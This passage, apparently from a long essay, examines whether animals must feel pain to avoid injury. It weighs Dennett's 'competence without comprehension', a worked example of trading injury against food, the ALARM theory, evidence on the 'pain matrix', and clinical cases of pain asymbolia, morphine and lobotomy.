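Other accounts give the feeling itself a function. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Evolution of Pain*, holds that natural selection made pain as painful as it could be while still working properly, just as it made eyes that see well. *Discover*'s *Why Does Pain Hurt?* describes the general view that the experience of pain is an adaptation, and notes that this view assumes consciousness evolved to have a causal role. Neither claim concerns understanding. The competence argument combines them with Dennett's idea to reach the conclusion that animals need to feel pain *because* they can't understand injury. Moncoucy and colleagues suggest something similar about what feeling first evolved to do.

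Dennett came close to this idea in his reply to Clatterbuck. She had asked what selects among the actions that a Popperian creature tries out in its internal model. The world can't correct the creature before it acts, and nothing inside its head acts as a judge. Dennett suggested that in simple Popperian creatures, immediate emotional reactions rank the options. Some of the actions the creature anticipates have a sort of bad smell, so it avoids them.

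Dennett's example is the *Garcia effect*, in which a rat that falls ill after eating something with a distinctive flavour avoids that flavour afterwards. One bad experience is enough, while a more Skinnerian animal would need several. The rat doesn't know what poison is, and an experimenter can easily trick it by pairing a harmless food with illness. He says it has "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model".

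This is half of the competence argument, since an emotional reaction takes the place of understanding. But Dennett doesn't say the rat has to feel the reaction. He then describes people who shy away from an idea because they dislike its "smell", and he calls such influences subliminal because people typically don't notice them. An unnoticed influence might still be a feeling, as when someone in a bad mood blames the weather. Dennett's remark therefore doesn't rule out that feeling does the ranking, but it gives no reason to think feeling is needed.

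Dennett's account of cuteness counts more strongly against the idea that felt pain replaces understanding. He says that without the expectations he describes, cuteness could work "subliminally", outside our notice. In the same paper he says that *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience as many philosophers conceive of them, are "unnecessary and may be jettisoned without loss", which also points away from the idea. He doesn't endorse the idea in the 2009 paper, either of the 2015 papers or the two 2018 replies.

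### Competence without feeling

A sceptic can also use Dennett's phrase against the competence argument. A pocket calculator does arithmetic without understanding it, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. If animals can avoid injury without understanding it, the sceptic can ask why they couldn't also avoid it without feeling pain.

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) raised a similar challenge with Cog, a humanoid robot that a team at MIT was then building. Cog was to have sensors for touch and "pain", and Dennett hoped it would learn to protect its own body. He imagined Cog finding a thorn in its finger, recognising the thorn as bad, being "moved somehow" to pull it out, and succeeding. He thought it would be hard to persuade the engineers that Cog still lacked some special ingredient of human thorn-removal. He expected them to ask what Cog would fail to do without it.

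Anyone who thinks pain has to be felt should be able to answer the engineers. But the example assumes that Cog succeeds, and the word "somehow" stands in for the step that the two sides disagree about. A defender of the competence argument can also say that feeling is what moves animals to act. Even a robot that removed a thorn without feeling anything wouldn't refute this, because animals and robots could do the same task in different ways.

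The idea of competence without comprehension doesn't settle whether consciousness is the brain's main activity or a side effect, because understanding and feeling are different things. A dental patient under local anaesthetic may know what the drill is doing, and why it would be dangerous to move, without feeling any pain. A toddler with an ear infection feels pain without knowing what an infection is. So we can't infer from an animal's lack of one whether it has the other.

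The competence argument therefore needs the extra premise that at least one part of avoiding injury requires either understanding or feeling, so that an animal without understanding must feel. The sceptic needs to add that unfelt processes can do everything an animal does to avoid injury. Calculators don't establish that, because a calculator only does arithmetic, while an injured animal has to weigh the injury against hunger, predators and the needs of its young.

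Dennett's rule is about where to put the burden of proof. A sceptic might extend it from comprehension to feeling, and credit an animal with pain only when nothing else could explain its behaviour, but this wouldn't show that the animal feels nothing. The philosopher Colin Allen (2004), in *Animal Pain*, describes nociception as one of the most primitive sensory capacities, and treats the question of which animals consciously feel pain as a separate one. The same problem arises with taste. According to a study that Butterfill cites, sea anemones come to avoid a type of food after a single bitter encounter. An anemone has no brain and surely doesn't know that bitter things are often poisonous, but we can't tell from its competence whether the food tasted bad to it.

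## The argument from damage avoidance to felt pain

The competence argument starts with biology and ends with a claim about feeling. It has five steps:

1. Damage to the body lowers an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing.
2. A fixed reflex is a poor guide when an animal has to weigh damage against other goals, such as eating.
3. The animal cannot know the evolutionary reason for avoiding damage.
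4. So the damage signal must have a force of its own.
5. So the animal feels the signal, as pain.

Biologists can test the first three steps. The fourth is an inference about how a nervous system has to work, namely that the signal needs *intrinsic salience*, the power to seize attention and motivate action before the animal has worked out why the damage matters. None of these steps mentions experience, so the fifth follows only with a further premise, that a signal cannot have intrinsic salience unless the animal feels it. Theories often pass over this point, and *What is consciousness and what it is for* criticizes many proposed functions of consciousness for leaving out its phenomenal side.

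### The biological steps

*Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* takes as its premise that the mechanisms of pain evolved from older ones, which detected tissue damage and motivated animals to limit it. Such mechanisms can greatly improve survival. Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, describe an experiment in which injured squid made extra efforts to escape when they detected signs of a predator. Their survival rate was almost double that of squid that had been under anaesthetic during the injury. The anaesthetic would have removed any feeling of pain along with the nociception, so the experiment doesn't show which of them improved survival.

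Reflexes are also too rigid for some situations. According to *Pain: Behavioural expression and response in an evolutionary framework*, pain at full strength would disable an animal under attack, and the brain can turn it up or down as needed. Farnsworth and Elwood cite a study in which researchers gave goldfish electric shocks in the part of a tank where the fish had learned to feed. Hungrier fish spent more time there, while stronger shocks made the fish more likely to flee.

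An animal can sometimes weigh one thing against another without planning. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, combines attractive and repellent signals in a circuit that controls its movements. In the simplest systems of this kind, one signal raises the threshold for responding to another. This works well for a few signals, but ten signals that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations. An animal that can predict and compare the results of its possible actions doesn't need a rule for every combination.

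The third step, that animals cannot know why they should avoid damage, is also well supported. Moncoucy and colleagues point out in *The value of consciousness* that no organism can observe its own fitness, because fitness depends on things like the next generation's gene pool.

But the argument may not depend on the animal's ignorance of injury. Knowing that a burn can become infected will make a doctor protect it only if infection, or something it leads to, already matters to the doctor. Ignorance explains why evolution couldn't rely on understanding, but even an animal that understood injury completely would need a signal that counted as bad without a further reason. If so, pain is more than a substitute for understanding, and we shouldn't expect a species that comes to understand injury to stop needing it.

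Mikhalevich quotes two philosophers on this force. Birch thinks of valence as a command to get more or less of an experience, and Veit calls it a "common currency" for choosing between actions. The two ideas are related, because a command to leave is no use to a hungry animal unless it has a strength. The animal also needs to know how much food would make it worth staying.

### A worked example

Suppose an animal is eating from a thorny bush. The food adds 5 units of survival and reproduction, and each unit of injury subtracts 2. Leaving is worth 0, and staying is worth 5 − (2 × injury level).

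| | Injury level 2 | Injury level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Leaves | Leaves |
| Planner that knows only the injury level | Has no rate of exchange | Has no rate of exchange |
| Planner with a weight of 2 | 5 − 4 = +1, stays | 5 − 6 = −1, leaves |

The reflex makes the right choice at level 3, but at level 2 it gives up food that is worth more than avoiding the injury. A planner that receives only "injury level 3" can't improve on this, because it has no information about how much food would offset that injury. Subtracting 3 from 5 would assume that one unit of injury is as bad as one unit of food is good. The planner with the weight gets both cases right. If it becomes so hungry that the food is worth 8, it will stay even at level 3, because 8 − 6 = 2. The goldfish behaved in much the same way.

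Selection can get the weight roughly right without any animal working it out or knowing what it is for. Animals that inherit a weight of 1 get 5 − 3 = 2 at level 3, so they stay, although staying makes them worse off by 1. Animals that inherit a weight of 4 get 5 − 8 = −3 at level 2, so they abandon food that was worth the injury. Any weight between about 1.7 and 2.5 gives the right choice at both levels, and animals that inherit such a weight will tend to have more offspring.

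The calculation uses only amounts of food, amounts of injury and a rate of exchange between them, so the result is the same whether or not the injury hurts. *Discover* gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward function makes it avoid danger without any feeling. The weight also has the force that the fourth step requires, because it changes what the animal does without the animal needing a reason. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted in *Phenomenal consciousness*, had the same worry about consciousness in general. He wrote that, as far as anybody knows, "anything that our conscious minds can do they could ..." without being conscious.

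The example does not show that animals avoid damage without feeling pain. In a nervous system, a worse injury may get more weight because it hurts more, much as Block's hydraulic computer uses water to compute even though electricity could be used instead. The competence argument therefore has a strong form, that only a felt signal could give worse injuries more weight, and a weak form, that a felt signal happens to do so in animals. The example counts against the strong form, and the weak form needs evidence about real nervous systems.

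### Whether a planner needs something to matter

*The motivational regress*, an informal essay on the online forum LessWrong, defends the strong form for humans. LessWrong labels it "difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags", but the essay addresses the problem of built-in weights more directly than the academic versions do.

The essay calls the human ability to reason about possible futures the "Planner". The Planner can compare outcomes, but by default it has no reason to prefer any of them. It might hunt because the body needs food, and care about food because the body will otherwise die. But this doesn't help unless the Planner already cares whether the body dies, or whether the Planner itself survives. Since each reason needs another reason behind it, the essay concludes that something must matter to the Planner without a further reason, or it will be unable to act.

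A single built-in objective, such as staying alive or leaving as many descendants as possible, could end the regress, and the Planner would work out the rest. The essay gives two reasons why evolution didn't do this. First, evolution modifies what already exists, and each generation has to survive on the drives it inherits. So brains have separate signals for hunger, thirst and pain, and no reading of overall fitness. The essay compares the Planner to a chief executive who hears only how loudly each head of department is yelling. Second, a single objective would help only a Planner that was close to perfectly rational. By the time such a Planner evolved, the older drives would already produce much the same behaviour, so replacing them would bring little benefit.

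People clearly don't care only about passing on their genes. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay about why humans have so many motives, imagines what would happen if they did. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren, and any woman who became too ill to be worth feeding would kill herself.

But the weight in the example is a rate of exchange between injury and food, not an overall objective, and evolution could adjust it by the same kind of tinkering that *The motivational regress* describes.

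The essay replies that if weights drive behaviour directly, they bypass the Planner, and the result is only a more advanced reflex. If the Planner receives the weights as information, they have no influence on it until something makes it care about them. The essay gives the example of anger that consisted only of a red mist over everything a person saw, which would carry information but wouldn't push the person to act. Having several built-in objectives wouldn't help either, because they would sometimes conflict. Something would have to decide between them, and according to the essay this must be either a higher objective or something with intrinsic value.

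This overlooks a simpler arrangement, in which the Planner predicts outcomes, the weights score them, and the brain carries out the action with the highest score. Suppose the animal at injury level 2 predicts that it could grab most of the food and run. The food is worth 4 and the one unit of injury subtracts 2, so this option scores 2, while staying scores 1. A reflex could not have found this option, so the weight has not bypassed the Planner. The scores also settle conflicts between goals. The brain needs no higher objective to choose 2 over 1, just as kitchen scales need none to tip towards the heavier side, so a plain weight ends the regress.

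Feeling would not end the regress either, unless it also moved the Planner. Dennett thought that theories of consciousness neglect the question "then what happens?", which Fitch and colleagues suggest calling Dennett's question, and it applies to felt pain too. If the Planner could register "injury cost 6" and remain unmoved, it could presumably feel a pain and remain unmoved. Some people come close to this. *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative* describes patients with dissociative conditions who report that pain is present but emotionally distant. People with pain asymbolia recognise pain but are not distressed by it. The sensation of pain can apparently lose its power to motivate, so the sensation alone can't stop the regress.

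The essay tries to explain feeling through the self. The Planner will make long-term plans for the body only if it treats the body's interests as its own. According to the essay, evolution achieved this by attaching good and bad signals to the brain's model of the body, which then became a model of a self. Once the Planner identifies with this self, damage appears to it as "my pain". The essay then says that the Planner must be able to feel such states, or they could not motivate it.

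That last step assumes what the example put in doubt. A brain could use the same sort of calculations to represent damage as its own and plan to prevent more of it next week. The author expects this objection, and says the likely critics include people who accept the evolutionary reasoning but deny that feeling follows from it.

The essay's evidence better supports the weak form of the argument. People do not feel the release of insulin or the production of white blood cells, because they cannot plan either one. They do feel hunger, because finding food takes planning, and breathlessness, because they can hold their breath. This pattern suggests that feeling is related to decisions. It also fits the idea that these signals only need to reach the systems that plan, which is a matter of access.

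The essay also describes akinetic mutism, a condition in which patients are awake and often understand speech but hardly speak or move. One patient later said that her mind had been "empty" and that nothing "mattered". The condition usually follows damage to brain areas important for motivation, and such damage could remove the weights and the feelings together.

### Animals that choose

Farnsworth and Elwood, biologists at Queen's University Belfast, argue that an animal needs pain only if it can choose freely between actions. An animal has this ability, which they call *anticipatory behavioural autonomy*, if it uses an internal model to predict the outcome of each available action and selects an action by how desirable its predicted outcome is. An organism that follows rules such as "in state S, do X" has no use for pain, however complicated the rules are, because the rules already determine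 what it will do. An animal that chooses needs something that draws its attention to an injury but still lets it deal with a more urgent matter first.

The evidence includes an experiment in which researchers gave 123 hermit crabs a standard electric shock inside their shells. Sixty-one crabs left their shells, and 29 of those groomed the spot on the abdomen where they had been shocked. Fifty-seven of the 61 later went back in. In other experiments, whether a crab left depended on the quality of its shell and the presence of a predator's smell. Bumblebees traded off heat against better food, using colours they had learned to associate with each. When researchers touched crayfish with a hot soldering iron, some grabbed it by the shaft instead of backing away.

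Farnsworth and Elwood doubt that an inbuilt algorithm could produce such trade-offs, because it would have to be complex and the situations seem to be new to the animals. But subtracting the harm from the reward is enough to make an animal stay for good food and leave for poor food. The bees could learn which colour meant heat and which meant sugar without changing the weight they gave to heat. Trade-offs are good evidence that an animal can compare injury and reward on a common scale, but weaker evidence that it feels anything.

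Farnsworth and Elwood's model has a common scale of this kind. They suggest that a hormone might carry it, since hormones can reach every part of the animal that controls behaviour. They accept that a signal ranking the predicted outcomes could work as a distress signal without yet being pain. They also accept that a small system could anticipate the future by following fixed rules, without needing pain.

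To get from this signal to pain, they add a model of the self. The model enters one of very many possible states, depending on the difference between the animal's present condition and the condition it seeks, such as being uninjured. The state affects the animal's hormones, which make some actions easier to start and others harder. When the difference comes from serious damage, escaping and guarding the wound become easy and nearly everything else stops.

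They propose that pain is what it is like for the whole animal to be in such a state, and that it feels bad because the state is so far from the one the animal seeks. They see no need for another part of the brain to turn the state into an experience.

The argument gets from damage avoidance to felt pain by identifying the feeling with the state. If the two are the same, a weight in the right kind of self-model would already be part of a feeling, and it would make no sense to ask whether the weight could replace the feeling. If they are different, the same model could guide an animal that felt nothing. The crabs and bees would behave the same way in either case, so we can't tell from their behaviour which is true. Farnsworth and Elwood call their approach functionalist, and its success depends on whether functionalism is right about feeling.

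### Value for someone

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, think a plain weight would leave out what matters most. A learning algorithm maximises its reward because its programmers built it that way, but the reward is worth nothing to the algorithm. They ask whether anyone would work for money they could never spend, just to see their balance go up. They also compare a hospital meal with a drip that restores the same nutrients but has no taste for the patient to like or dislike. In their view, experience has value in itself, and conscious beings act because they care about their experiences.

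On this account, a weight of 2 might make an animal leave the thorn bush, but the injury would not matter *to* the animal. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to care whether animals feel. But it doesn't explain what an animal gains by having things matter to it in this sense, since an animal that feels the thorns and one that only does the sum both leave at level 3.

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry support their view with a thought experiment by the philosopher Charles Siewert, in which people can accept a reward for becoming philosophical zombies. They expect most people to refuse, except perhaps to save the life of someone they love or to cure cancer. Refusing would show that people value experience, but not that experience changes behaviour, because Siewert stipulates that behaviour stays the same. Later in the paper, they say that zombies would have no motivation to do anything.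 Zombies that did nothing would behave differently from people, so they can't be the zombies in Siewert's thought experiment.

TN, a blind man, walked down a corridor without hitting the obstacles in it. He still needed a guide in everyday life, even after people told him about his ability. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry infer that his lack of visual experience took away his willingness to find his own way. But TN also lacked access to what his eyes detected. He had good reason to want a guide, because he couldn't have said where the next obstacle was.

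Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry accept that some valuation is unconscious, such as a bacterium's response to food. Moncoucy and colleagues, who develop the same theory, concede that unconscious systems could in principle do the signalling they attribute to feeling. They reply that feelings have since become goals in themselves. People eat sugar when they don't need energy, and parachute off cliffs for the thrill. Moncoucy and colleagues argue that an explanation of this behaviour has to include the feeling, because the behaviour no longer serves the purpose for which the feeling evolved.

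An animal with a plain weight could also start to treat lowering the signal as a goal in itself. Suppose it finds a leaf that numbs the skin, so that its injury signal falls from 3 to 1 while the thorns do the same damage. Its sum rises from 5 − 6 = −1 to 5 − 2 = 3, so it will chew the leaf and stay at the bush, although it is still worse off by 1 if it stays. We can explain why it lowers the signal at its body's expense without mentioning a feeling.

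Moncoucy and colleagues also point out that people who seek pleasure are trying to have an experience, and don't think of themselves as trying to stimulate their opioid receptors. But people wanted water long before anyone knew it was H<sub>2</sub>O. What people think they want doesn't show whether the feeling is something more than the signal.

### Pain as an early alarm

Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, place pain at an earlier stage of evolution, before animals did much weighing. In their ALARM theory, the most primitive form of consciousness is *basic arousal*, a sensitivity to pain, pleasure and other basic states that does not need focused attention.

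According to the theory, basic arousal evolved for emergencies. The body normally controls its temperature by small adjustments, such as sweating a little more, but these are too slow for an animal that suddenly enters a very hot place. Its brain has to interrupt them, give the heat signal "100% weight" and start an escape at once. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Why Do We Have a Consciousness?* (2025), Newen calls pain "an extremely efficient means for perceiving damage to the body".

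Newen and Montemayor argue that basic arousal does not need the cortex, which expanded late in evolution. They cite children born without a cortex who seem to feel comfort and distress. Cats without a cortex can also move about purposefully and solve a visual task in a maze. In another experiment, researchers stimulated part of the thalamus in anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys woke up and reacted to painful stimuli, but they were not alert enough for tasks that require focused attention. Such behaviour supports the claim about feeling only if it is a sign of feeling, which a sceptic would deny.

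If the alarm has 100% of the weight, food has no effect on the decision, and the animal leaves at injury level 2 as well as level 3, just as it did with the reflex. Newen and Montemayor say that basic arousal relies on fairly rigid programmes and involves no choice. This conflicts with Farnsworth and Elwood's view that pain is useful only to animals that have a choice.

In the ALARM theory, animals can weigh pain against other things once they have *general alertness*, which adds focused attention. Someone carrying Morsella's scorching plate could then weigh the burn against the consequences of dropping it, unless the pain overwhelmed the comparison. Humans and some other animals also have *reflexive consciousness*, an awareness of their own minds and those of others. This awareness lets the person hold on to the plate just to impress people.

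Newen and Montemayor concede that an alarm could in principle work without consciousness, as the withdrawal reflex does when someone touches a hot stove. They think the pain is useful mainly afterwards, because it continues and makes the person keep the hand off the stove and rest it while it heals. They also think pain makes learning faster and more general. A single burn is enough to teach the person to avoid the stove and other things that hurt, even ones that have never hurt them before. They argue that unconscious learning typically needs repetition and forms only limited associations.

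A plain weight can explain why the person rests the hand. If the injury signal starts at 3 and falls slowly as the burn heals, the penalty for using the hand will start at 6 and gradually shrink, so the person will start using it again as it recovers. A weight can also explain some of the generality. If burns, cuts and stings all raise the same signal, an animal needs only one rule to avoid them.

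The claim about the speed of learning, by contrast, concerns what unconscious processes in real brains can do. The rat in Dennett's example learned to avoid a flavour after one illness, but it may well have felt sick, so the example doesn't show whether unconscious processes can learn that quickly. If experiments found that animals learn from a single injury only when they are conscious of it, that would support the weak form of the competence argument, provided that the researchers could separate feeling the injury from having access to information about it.

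## How injury signals become pain, and cases where the parts separate

According to the weak form of the competence argument, an injury affects decisions in animals like us because it hurts. We can test this by following the signal from the skin to find where feeling arises, and by studying people who have lost part of the process through a brain injury, a drug or a faulty gene.

### From the skin to the next action

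When a finger touches a hot pan, the heat activates nerve endings that respond only above certain temperatures. On the foot, slow nerve fibres start to respond at about 42 °C and fast ones at about 44 to 46 °C, according to *Single and double pain responses to individually titrated ultra-short laser stimulation*. Volunteers in that study felt only a delayed pain when the laser pulse was weak, but a stronger pulse also caused an immediate pain.

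*Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex* describes the immediate pain as pricking and the delayed pain as burning. At the speeds Plaghki and colleagues worked out for the two sets of fibres, a signal takes about 60 milliseconds to travel the 80 centimetres from the finger to the spinal cord along the fast fibres, and about a second along the slow ones.

In the spinal cord, the signal takes one route back out to the muscles, which produces the withdrawal reflex, and another up to the brain. The times below come from experiments by Thorell and colleagues, from *Somatotopic Representation*, and from two other laser studies, *Pain relief by touch* and *Laser-Evoked Vertex Potentials Predict Defensive Motor Actions*.

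| Event | Stimulus | Time after the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex in a leg muscle | Shock to the sole of the foot | 50–150 ms, average 96 ms |
| Early brain response | Laser on the back of the hand | About 160 ms |
| Largest brain response | Laser on the back of the hand | 200–350 ms |
| Response to a pulse the person noticed | Laser | Under 650 ms |
| Response in a task that involved reaching or withdrawing | Laser | About 800 ms |

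The experiments used different stimuli on different parts of the body, so the table is only a rough guide. It also doesn't show when the feeling starts. As Plaghki and colleagues explain, a reaction time includes the signal's travel to the central nervous system, a decision, and the signal's travel back out to the muscles. The feeling could begin at any of several points in that sequence. *Modulating Neural Circuits of Pain in Preclinical Models* reports that some brain areas, including the amygdala and the back of the insula, become active before people consciously feel pain, while the front of the insula and the prefrontal cortex are active during it. The amygdala and the insula are both involved in emotion, so some emotional processing may start before the pain does.

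The reflex and pain can also occur without each other. Thorell and colleagues needed stronger shocks to produce a painful reflex than to produce pain alone. Half of their participants had fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread long-term pain. These patients rated the shocks as more painful than healthy volunteers did, but their reflexes were no faster. *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans* notes that researchers once hoped to use the reflex to measure pain, but that several studies have since found no clear relationship between the two.

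Felt pain could still affect what happens after the reflex, such as whether the person touches the pan again, runs the finger under cold water or protects it for the next few days.

### Learning without a brain

Some of this later behaviour may not need feeling either. Allen describes experiments by James Grau on rats whose spinal cords had been cut at the neck, so no signal from the hind legs could reach the brain. When Grau shocked their hind legs, the spinal cord learned to associate other stimuli with the shocks. It learned less about a stimulus that had already occurred many times without a shock, and less about a faint stimulus when a more noticeable one was present. In intact animals, researchers usually explain both effects by attention. The rats almost certainly felt no pain from the shocks, so this kind of learning doesn't require pain.

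Other kinds of learning seem to need the brain, and one may need consciousness. Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at their eyes. Everyone learned to blink at the tone if it was still playing when the puff arrived. When the tone stopped half a second or a second before the puff, only some people learned, and they were the same people who could later say how the tone and the puff were related in time.

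Allen treats this as a lead to follow up. It is relevant to injury because harm often comes some time after the action that caused it. But Clark and Squire measured awareness by what people could report, which is access, so the experiment doesn't show that people needed to *feel* the puff to learn. It also had little to do with pain.

### The sensory part and the unpleasant part

Pain has a sensory part, which includes where it is, what kind it is and how strong it is. It also has an unpleasant part, which makes a person want the pain to stop. A dull ache in the knee and a sharp sting on the finger differ in their sensory part but may be equally unpleasant.

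On the usual account, each part of pain has its own brain network. According to *Brain processing of pain in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, the sensory network includes the back of the insula, a region folded inside the cortex, and the areas of cortex that process touch. The network for emotion and evaluation includes the front of the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the prefrontal cortex.

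One patient seems to have had the unpleasantness of pain without most of the sensation. Markus Ploner and colleagues published the case in 1999, and *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on learning systems, summarises it. A stroke had damaged the part of the man's cortex that processes touch. When the researchers applied enough heat to one spot on his arm, he became agitated and described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling, but he couldn't say where on the arm it was, and he rejected words such as "burning" and even "slight pain".

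Allen cites a review by Robert Coghill, who accepts that experiments can separate the sensory and emotional parts of pain but doubts that separate brain structures handle them in parallel. Areas that researchers associate with emotion also process sensory information, and destroying any single region does not completely eliminate pain.

### Brain activity that tracks salience

Painful stimuli reliably activate a set of brain regions called the *pain matrix*, which includes the thalamus, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the areas of cortex that process touch. The activity is often stronger when people report more pain. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* lists conclusions that researchers have drawn from these findings, including that minimally conscious patients can feel pain because their pain matrix responds.

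That inference works only if nothing else activates these regions in the same way. A pinprick is painful, but like a loud bang, it is also sudden and *salient*, meaning that it stands out from whatever else is going on and draws attention. If the regions respond to salience, they will respond to most painful stimuli whether or not the activity has anything to do with pain.

In *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals* (2016), Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues tried to separate pain from salience by scanning two people who had never been able to feel pain and four people of similar age who could. They pressed a probe with a 0.2-millimetre tip against the back of each person's right hand 24 times, for one second each time. Everyone then gave separate ratings, from 0 to 10, for the sensation and the pain.

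The two groups found the probe about equally intense, with average ratings of 4.6 for the pain-free pair and 4.4 for the others. The others rated its painfulness at 3.2 on average, while the pain-free pair felt no pain from it. Yet both pain-free people had normal activity in the pain matrix, the set of brain regions that painful stimuli commonly activate. Salomons and colleagues defined the matrix using the results of 139 earlier studies, and they found no significant difference between the groups, either in the matrix as a whole or in any of the four main regions they tested.

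Comparing two people with four could easily miss a real difference, so the study doesn't show that the groups' brains responded identically. The activity in each pain-free person is stronger evidence, because even one person whose pain matrix responds to a painless probe shows that such a response doesn't prove someone is in pain.

The pain-free pair in the study had a mutation that disables Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells and that pain-sensing nerves need to send their signals. Their brains presumably received information about touch, with little or no signal of damage. The scans therefore don't show what happens in nociception without feeling, when a normal damage signal reaches the brain of someone who feels no pain. Other mutations make the same channel overactive, and according to *Brain activity associated with pain in inherited erythromelalgia*, people who have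 them can be in pain without any stimulus.

The mutation affects one aspect of touch, although Salomons and colleagues assumed that it leaves touch fully intact. In a later study, *Nav1.7 is required for normal C-low threshold mechanoreceptor function*, eight healthy people rated slow strokes of a brush on the forearm as more pleasant than fast ones, but three people with the mutation did not. They could still tell that the fast strokes were more intense. These people therefore lack some of the pleasantness of touch as well as pain.

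Later work mostly supports the view that the matrix is not specific to pain. *A Multisensory fMRI Investigation of Nociceptive-Preferential Cortical Regions and Responses* reports growing evidence that sights, sounds and touch can activate almost all of the matrix's cortical regions. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a 2026 review, says these responses depend heavily on whether a stimulus is new, whether the person expects it and how much attention they give it. The largest brain response to a laser pulse, which comes 200 to 350 milliseconds later, also resembles the response to sudden stimuli in the other senses.

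Some researchers still think that part of the activity is specific to pain, and look for it in patterns across many regions instead of single ones. One such pattern, the NPS, tracks levels of pain caused by nociception. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) found that placebo treatments had only very small effects on it, and concluded that placebos change pain mainly through other processes in the brain. Even a good measure of the incoming signal can therefore leave out much of what determines how much something hurts.

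Damage to the matrix does not reliably remove suffering either. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The patient still pulled away from painful stimuli, cried out, grimaced and reported suffering, sometimes more than expected. The study suggests that these regions may help regulate pain rather than produce it.

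These findings complicate the fourth step of the competence argument, because a signal can have one part of intrinsic salience, seizing attention, without the other, motivating a person to make it stop. The probe was as intense for the pain-free pair as for everyone else and activated the same regions, but it didn't hurt.

### People who feel pain but do not mind it

People with pain asymbolia recognise pain but are not distressed by it. The condition usually follows a stroke or a tumour that damages the insula or nearby areas. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first patient in 1928, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases since then.

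*Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain 2014) collects the evidence from the clearest case studies. Doctors pricked and pinched these patients, gave them electric shocks and put their hands in very hot or cold water. None of the six patients in a 1988 study by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues pulled away or grimaced, and some smiled or laughed. They were not numb, since they said the stimuli hurt and their hearts still beat faster when something hurt them. They had also felt pain normally for most of their lives. Their failure to pull away is surprising if the withdrawal reflex needs only the spinal cord, and it suggests that the brain can suppress the reflex.

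The patients were also indifferent to threats that involved no pain. They didn't react when investigators came at them with hammers and knives, and most of Berthier's patients did nothing when he warned them that he was about to hurt them. Some patients put their fingers into flames, and a lorry almost ran over one of Stengel's patients, who had recognised the sound of its horn but stayed where he was.

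The philosopher Nikola Grahek explained asymbolia as pain without its unpleasant part, like a security system that detects an intruder but doesn't sound the alarm. This explains why the patients don't pull away from a pinprick. But it can't explain the patient who didn't step aside for a lorry, because the lorry hadn't hurt him yet.

Colin Klein explains asymbolia differently. He thinks the patients' pain is as unpleasant as anyone's, but they have lost a basic kind of care for their own bodies. This can explain their indifference to threats, because a person who doesn't care about being injured has no reason to avoid a lorry or a knife.

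Bain accepts that the patients no longer care about their bodies, but he rejects the claim that their pain is still unpleasant, because they say it isn't and they don't grimace or get angry with the people who cause it. He also asks why not caring about their body would stop someone from being motivated by unpleasant pain, since a person might want an unpleasant experience to end just because it is unpleasant.

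His own explanation combines the two. He thinks an unpleasant pain represents part of the body as damaged and the damage as bad. Only someone who cares about their body can experience damage to it as bad, just as only someone who cares about a vase will be afraid when a rock falls towards it. On his account, the patients' loss of care stops their pain from being unpleasant and also makes them indifferent to dangers such as knives and lorries.

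Bain's account fits more of the evidence than Klein's, but it has trouble explaining thirst. One patient still drank when he was thirsty. If thirst is unpleasant for the same reason as pain, a patient who doesn't care about his body shouldn't mind being thirsty. Bain suggests, among other replies, that caring about damage may differ from caring about the body's needs, and that the brain injury removed only the first. That is possible, but nothing else in the case studies supports it.

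Others have developed Klein's idea by comparing asymbolia with *depersonalisation*, in which people feel detached from their own bodies and experiences. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* quotes a patient with depersonalisation who felt anger only "from the outside", through its effects on the body. *Pain suffering and the self* proposes that in asymbolia the detachment applies only to pain, so patients recognise the pain but don't experience it as theirs.

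All these explanations depend on a small number of mostly old reports. Bain calls his conclusions tentative. One of Berthier's patients did respond to visual threats, and one of Stengel's grimaced. The patient who lost the insula on both sides still suffered, so damage to the insula doesn't always cause asymbolia.

If Bain is right, people stopped avoiding injury when their pain stopped being unpleasant, as the weak form of the competence argument predicts. But the same people also stopped avoiding things that didn't hurt. They had lost something broader than unpleasantness, such as the importance the brain gives to damage, and this loss could have removed both the unpleasantness and the avoidance. If Klein is right, unpleasant pain motivates only people who already care about their bodies.

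### Morphine and lobotomy

Morphine can also make people indifferent to pain. People who take it after pain has started often say that the pain is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it, whereas people who take it before a painful stimulus say that they feel no pain. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes a 1978 description of this by Dennett, who used such cases to question whether the ordinary idea of pain is coherent.

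Doctors once treated severe chronic pain with *lobotomy*, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. Patients often said afterwards that they still had the pain but it didn't bother them. Their reports resemble those of people with asymbolia, but Bain points out that lobotomy patients still wince and pull away when something new hurts them. He thinks the operation reduces their anxiety about the chronic pain and its causes, but may leave the pain just as unpleasant.

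According to Coghill's review, as Allen reports it, early studies of lobotomy patients did little to measure their pain. Later studies that measured it more carefully found that the patients complained less unprompted but tolerated brief painful stimuli less well than other people. Lobotomy therefore doesn't seem to turn pain into a neutral sensation. It is better evidence that worrying about a pain is separate from the pain's hurting.

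### Injuries in people who feel no pain

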